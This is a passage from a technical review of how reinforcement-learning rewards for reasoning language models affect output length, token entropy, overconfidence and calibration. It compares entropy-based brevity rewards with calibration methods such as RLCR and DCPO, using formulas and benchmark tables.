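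Cumulative entropy regulation, from Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, uses the average token entropy of the whole output, *H̄*. A wrong answer earns nothing. For a correct one, their formula simplifies to:

$$R = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\bar H}$$

A correct answer therefore receives a reward between 1 and 1.5, which is higher when entropy is lower. RENT, one of the label-free methods, also rewards low average token entropy, but it does so even when the answer is wrong.

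Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, argue that penalizing high entropy discourages the exploration a model needs to find the answer. They reward falls in entropy instead, because they found that correct traces contain more and larger falls than incorrect ones. For a trace of *T* tokens, they add up every fall larger than a small margin ε:

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_t \max(0,\ H_{t-1} - H_t - \varepsilon)}{\ln(T+1)}$$

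A correct answer receives a reward of 1 + 0.3 × ERR, up to a limit of 1.5, and a wrong one receives 0.1. A second phase of training drops the entropy bonus and compares each output's length with the others in its group. A correct answer then receives 1.14 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.86 if it is one standard deviation longer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6% accuracy when trained with both rewards at once, compared with 68.4% when trained in two phases. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to early pressure to be brief, which they say removes exploration before it has led to an answer.

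All three groups trained on the GSM8K training set, with these average results:

| Method | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.4% | 64.6% | 38% |
| PEAR | Qwen3-4B | 81.1% | 80.5% | 59% |
| PEAR | Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 83.1% | 55% |
| Cumulative entropy regulation | Qwen3-4B | 67.8% | 67.8% | 25% |
| Cumulative entropy regulation | Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 69.3% | 24% |
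| ERR+ | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.0% | 68.4% | 20% |
| ERR+ | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 82.5% | 10% |
| ERR+ | Qwen3-4B | 82.3% | 84.2% | 10% |
| ERR+ | Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 84.0% | 6% |

The benchmarks differ between methods, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The reduction in length also depends heavily on problem difficulty. With Qwen3-4B, cumulative entropy regulation cut length by 71% on GSM8K and 39% on MATH-500, but by only about 20% on the AIME competitions.

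PEAR looks less favourable when compared with ordinary GRPO. GRPO training on the same questions raised the three models' accuracy to 66.4%, 83.1% and 84.4%, which is between 1.3 and 2.6 points higher than with PEAR. When Jiang and colleagues retested PEAR, the losses on hard questions were much larger. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to 33.3%, or from 17 problems to 10, whereas Huang and colleagues had found no loss there. But the retested model also averaged 10,081 tokens on those problems, nearly twice the 5,685 in the original paper. The two groups used the same training questions and token limit, so some other detail of the implementation evidently affects the results. A developer can't rely on PEAR's reported savings on hard questions without repeating the test.

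The 1.5-billion-parameter model's ERR+ score of 68.4% comes from the best of four training runs. The four runs averaged 66.1%, with responses 15% shorter than before training. For the two Qwen3 models, the table uses averages recalculated from the individual benchmarks. The paper's printed averages would give larger savings, of 17% and 10%.

It is also unclear how much the entropy bonus contributes to ERR+. After the first phase, the falls in entropy totaled about 281 nats per trace on GSM8K, over roughly 1,600 tokens. The formula gives a bonus of about 11 for this total, far above the limit of 0.5. If the published settings are right, nearly every correct trace reaches the limit and earns the same reward, even though the bonus was meant to break such ties.

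### What the correctness condition prevents

All three methods give the entropy reward only for correct answers. If every sample for a question is wrong, low entropy adds no reward, so training doesn't make the model more certain of its mistake on that question. A model that gave the same answer to every question would lose most of its reward under these methods, but would still be rewarded if the reward didn't use labels.

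Bin and colleagues tested the condition by removing it from their method, again with Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.2% | 887 | 64.4% | 10,954 |
| Correctness, plus low entropy on any answer | 91.9% | 543 | 62.2% | 8,750 |
| Correctness, plus low entropy on correct answers | 94.1% | 391 | 61.1% | 9,216 |

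The entropy reward had lowered the GSM8K score by three points. Adding the condition recovered two of them, and responses were also shorter. On AIME, the score differed by only 1.1 points, a third of one problem, so the condition made no clear difference.

The condition checks only the final answer, so a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still earns the full bonus. It also doesn't stop a model from producing pointless changes in entropy. Under ERR+, a trace that repeatedly becomes uncertain and then certain again earns a bonus each time it becomes certain. Jiang and colleagues looked for such cycles by comparing the total rise in entropy with the total fall, and found a ratio of about 1. But entropy can't fall much further than it has risen, so any long trace would give a ratio near 1. They also counted changes of direction, which fell from 1,013 per trace under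 GRPO to 610 under ERR+. But the traces also became shorter, and the rate hardly changed, going from 44 to 46 per hundred tokens.

A more serious problem is that training on one set of questions changes the model's behaviour on others. Qwen3-4B already answers over 90% of GSM8K questions correctly, so it gets a higher reward for deciding sooner on nearly every training question and rarely encounters one where doing so is a mistake. Bin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a model settle on a wrong answer, particularly on hard questions.

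Cumulative entropy regulation teaches a model to finish with low entropy, which may remove a warning that is useful for early stopping. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, two models without long reasoning, average token entropy rose noticeably towards the end of wrong answers. If a model learns to finish wrong answers with low entropy too, a stopping rule can no longer use high entropy to recognize them. Accuracy and length don't show whether this has happened, so a developer has to measure the AUROC of entropy again after training.

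### Why a reward for correct answers still breeds overconfidence

Overconfidence can develop even without an entropy bonus. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a correctness reward depends only on the total probability of the correct traces, so a model can maximize it by putting all its probability on one of them. The paper states that every optimal model does this, but a model that spreads its probability over several correct traces gets the same reward. The proof shows only that the reward doesn't penalize concentrating probability on one correct trace.

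Certainty does no harm on a question the model always gets right, but it is a problem on questions the model can't distinguish. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the answer is A for 60 of them and B for 40. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is calibrated and gets 52 right on average, while one that always answers A gets 60 right. The reward therefore favours an answer entropy of zero, although the model is then wrong on 40 of the questions. Correct labels ensure that training favours the better answer, but they don't prevent it from removing the model's uncertainty.

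Ma and colleagues measured the effect in Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off. GRPO training raised its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the other measures changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
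| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE improved because accuracy rose towards the model's high confidence. Positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, got worse. It was also larger than ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so the researchers presumably averaged it over only the answers in those bins. In that case, the model was overconfident on fewer answers or by less overall, but where it was still overconfident, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger. A developer who tracked only ECE would have concluded that training had improved the model's confidence estimates, even though AUROC had fallen.

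Stated confidence can become useless under the same kind of training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Rewarded only for correctness, the model reached 63% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

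Jin and colleagues found that their model became more overconfident when training lowered token entropy and less so when training raised it. They trace most of the fall in entropy to outputs with above-average rewards. A model's most probable tokens appear most often in these outputs, and training on them makes those tokens even more probable. Training only on tokens from above-average outputs left an entropy of 0.015 nats, compared with 0.88 nats for training only on tokens from below-average outputs. Mathematics accuracy was nearly the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%. The researchers then adjusted the weight of the above-average outputs during training to hold entropy near a target. This gave 45.7% accuracy at 0.19 nats, compared with 45.0% at 0.018 nats for ordinary GRPO. So a developer can avoid most of the fall in entropy without losing accuracy, and this would probably limit overconfidence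 as well.

### Better direction, worse ranking

These results seem to contradict Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, who found that post-training makes falling entropy a better guide to correctness. Part of the apparent contradiction comes from the difference between calibration and discrimination. Their correlation depends on whether entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer fall together, not on how large the probabilities are. Suppose a model's confidence rises from 60% to 99% while its chance of being right rises from 50% to 70%. The model is now badly overconfident, even though its confidence rose along with its accuracy.

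That can't be the whole explanation, because discrimination also got worse. AUROC fell in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Jin and colleagues found a narrower probability gap, which they call miscalibration, but its main effect is to make right and wrong responses harder to rank.

The correlation is also measured within a single trace on one question, whereas AUROC compares finished answers to different questions. For example, 100 traces might all end with zero entropy, 80 on the correct answer and 20 on a wrong one. If the correlation between entropy and the correct answer's surprisal is 1 in each of the 80 and −1 in each of the 20, the average correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Yet the AUROC of the final entropy is 0.5, because every trace ends at the same value. Entropy can therefore fall with the correct answer's surprisal in most traces and still fail to show which traces ended on a wrong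 answer. A stopping rule that uses one threshold for all questions needs entropy both to fall with surprisal within a trace and to rank correct answers apart from wrong ones across questions.

The type of training may matter too. The clearest evidence that training can improve the direction of the correlation comes from supervised training on worked solutions, in a base model whose correlation was negative beforehand. The overconfidence experiments applied reinforcement learning to Qwen models, some of which were already strong at mathematics. Early training could plausibly tie a model's certainty to the correct answer, and later training could then remove the uncertainty that sets its wrong answers apart.

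Some of the conflict remains because, in *The Alignment Paradox*, semantic entropy ranked answers well for base models but barely better than chance for instruction-tuned ones, which a difference in training stage can't explain. The example with 100 traces could explain this result, but confirming that would require both measurements on the same models. The signals also differ, since Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated answer entropy from sampled continuations, while Jin and colleagues used the token probabilities of whole responses.

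### RLCR pays for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 100%, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.40. If it outputs 60%, the penalty is 0.16 when the answer is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A confidence of 60% gives the lowest average penalty.

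For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out to:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by setting *q* equal to *p*, which gives *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it lacks this property. At *p* = 0.6, the penalty averages 0.67 even when the model reports its confidence honestly, which leaves an average reward of −0.07. The model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The same is true whenever an answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

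To create genuine uncertainty, the researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from the HotpotQA questions. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
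| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the model trained with the correctness reward, and their accuracies were nearly the same (72.7% and 72.9%).

On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the correctness-trained model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, although their ECE was 0.36. These probabilities carried information about which answers were wrong that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect. An operator who only needs to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, and who can read token probabilities, may therefore not need RLCR.

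RLCR also makes responses longer, because the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Responses averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 92 under the correctness reward. Leaving out this reasoning reduced the average to 113 tokens and raised the ECE to 0.09. Outside HotpotQA, the ECE was still high at 0.21, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

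### When the model states only a few numbers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before training, Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 0.5. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR improved calibration (ECE fell) but not discrimination (AUROC didn't rise), because the model mostly switched between the same few values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on MATH-500, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

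Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. A model that almost never states 30% confidence therefore learns very slowly to do so when 30% would be right.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. The data is then balanced so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. Across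 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination at comparable accuracy.

RLCR's effect on AUROC is still unclear. Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on problems from the same collection, and the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.609 to 0.753. Using the model's shorter reasoning mode may account for some of the difference.

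### DCPO separates reasoning from confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration puts the two goals in conflict. Correct traces tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises the model's average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering that average.

Their method, DCPO, keeps the two apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The correctness reward affects only the tokens in the first part, and the calibration reward affects only those in the second. The target for the confidence is a mixture of the response's own correctness and the success rate of its group, as in CalibSFT. Average results on the five mathematics benchmarks were:

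| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Almost all of DCPO's advantage over RLCR is in accuracy, since their calibration errors are close. GRPO reaches 60.4% accuracy when the prompt doesn't ask for a confidence, so DCPO adds a calibrated confidence without losing accuracy. When the researchers removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which supports their explanation. But Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with a combined reward, so the conflict doesn't reduce accuracy equally for every model and task.

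DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a target. If the target were only whether the answer is right, the model could lower its penalty by exaggerating its confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.40 if the model claimed certainty and 0.48 if it claimed 60%. Using the group's success rate as the target removes this incentive, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same target. A mixture of the two targets worked best, with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.209 for the success rate alone and 0.138 for correctness alone.

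### Turning entropy into a confidence target

Entropy can also provide the target. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, train a model to state the uncertainty that repeated sampling would have revealed:

1. Sample several answers to each training question and represent each one as a vector, so that similar answers lie close together. Compute an entropy from the similarities.
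2. Use questions with known answers to convert the entropy into a probability of being wrong, with an S-shaped curve (a method called Platt scaling).
3. Show the model a question and its own finished answer, and reward it for stating an uncertainty close to that probability.

The answers stay fixed during this training, so it can't reduce their accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and search questions and also tested it on GSM8K, which it hadn't seen in this training:

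| Training | ECE, trained tasks | AUROC, trained tasks | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 0.519 | 32.2% | 0.538 |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning about uncertainty | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Entropy-based target | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

The entropy-based target gave much better calibration than the Brier reward, but slightly worse discrimination. On GSM8K, the entropy-based target cut ECE to a tenth of its starting value, while the Brier reward barely changed it. The test covered only one model, so the size of the advantage may differ for others.

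The method replaces repeated sampling with one short statement of uncertainty, but like entropy, it can't detect a mistake the model repeats in every sample. If a quarter of the answers on which all samples agree are wrong, the model should learn to state about 25% uncertainty for all of them, which is calibrated but doesn't identify the wrong ones.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the answer distribution. It converts semantic entropy, in nats, into a confidence of *e*^(−*H*), and rewards the model both for correct answers and for calibrating this confidence. Zero entropy gives a confidence of 1, an even split between two answers gives 0.5, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.72. This suits an entropy-based stopping rule better, because RLCR, DCPO and the method of Jenane and colleagues train the confidence that the model states and may leave its answer entropy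 as misleading as before.

An operator could also base a stopping rule on stated confidence, but would have to test that confidence at the probes and certify a threshold for it, as for any other signal. The test is needed because these methods train a model to judge an answer it has finished working out, while a probe elicits an answer from an unfinished trace.
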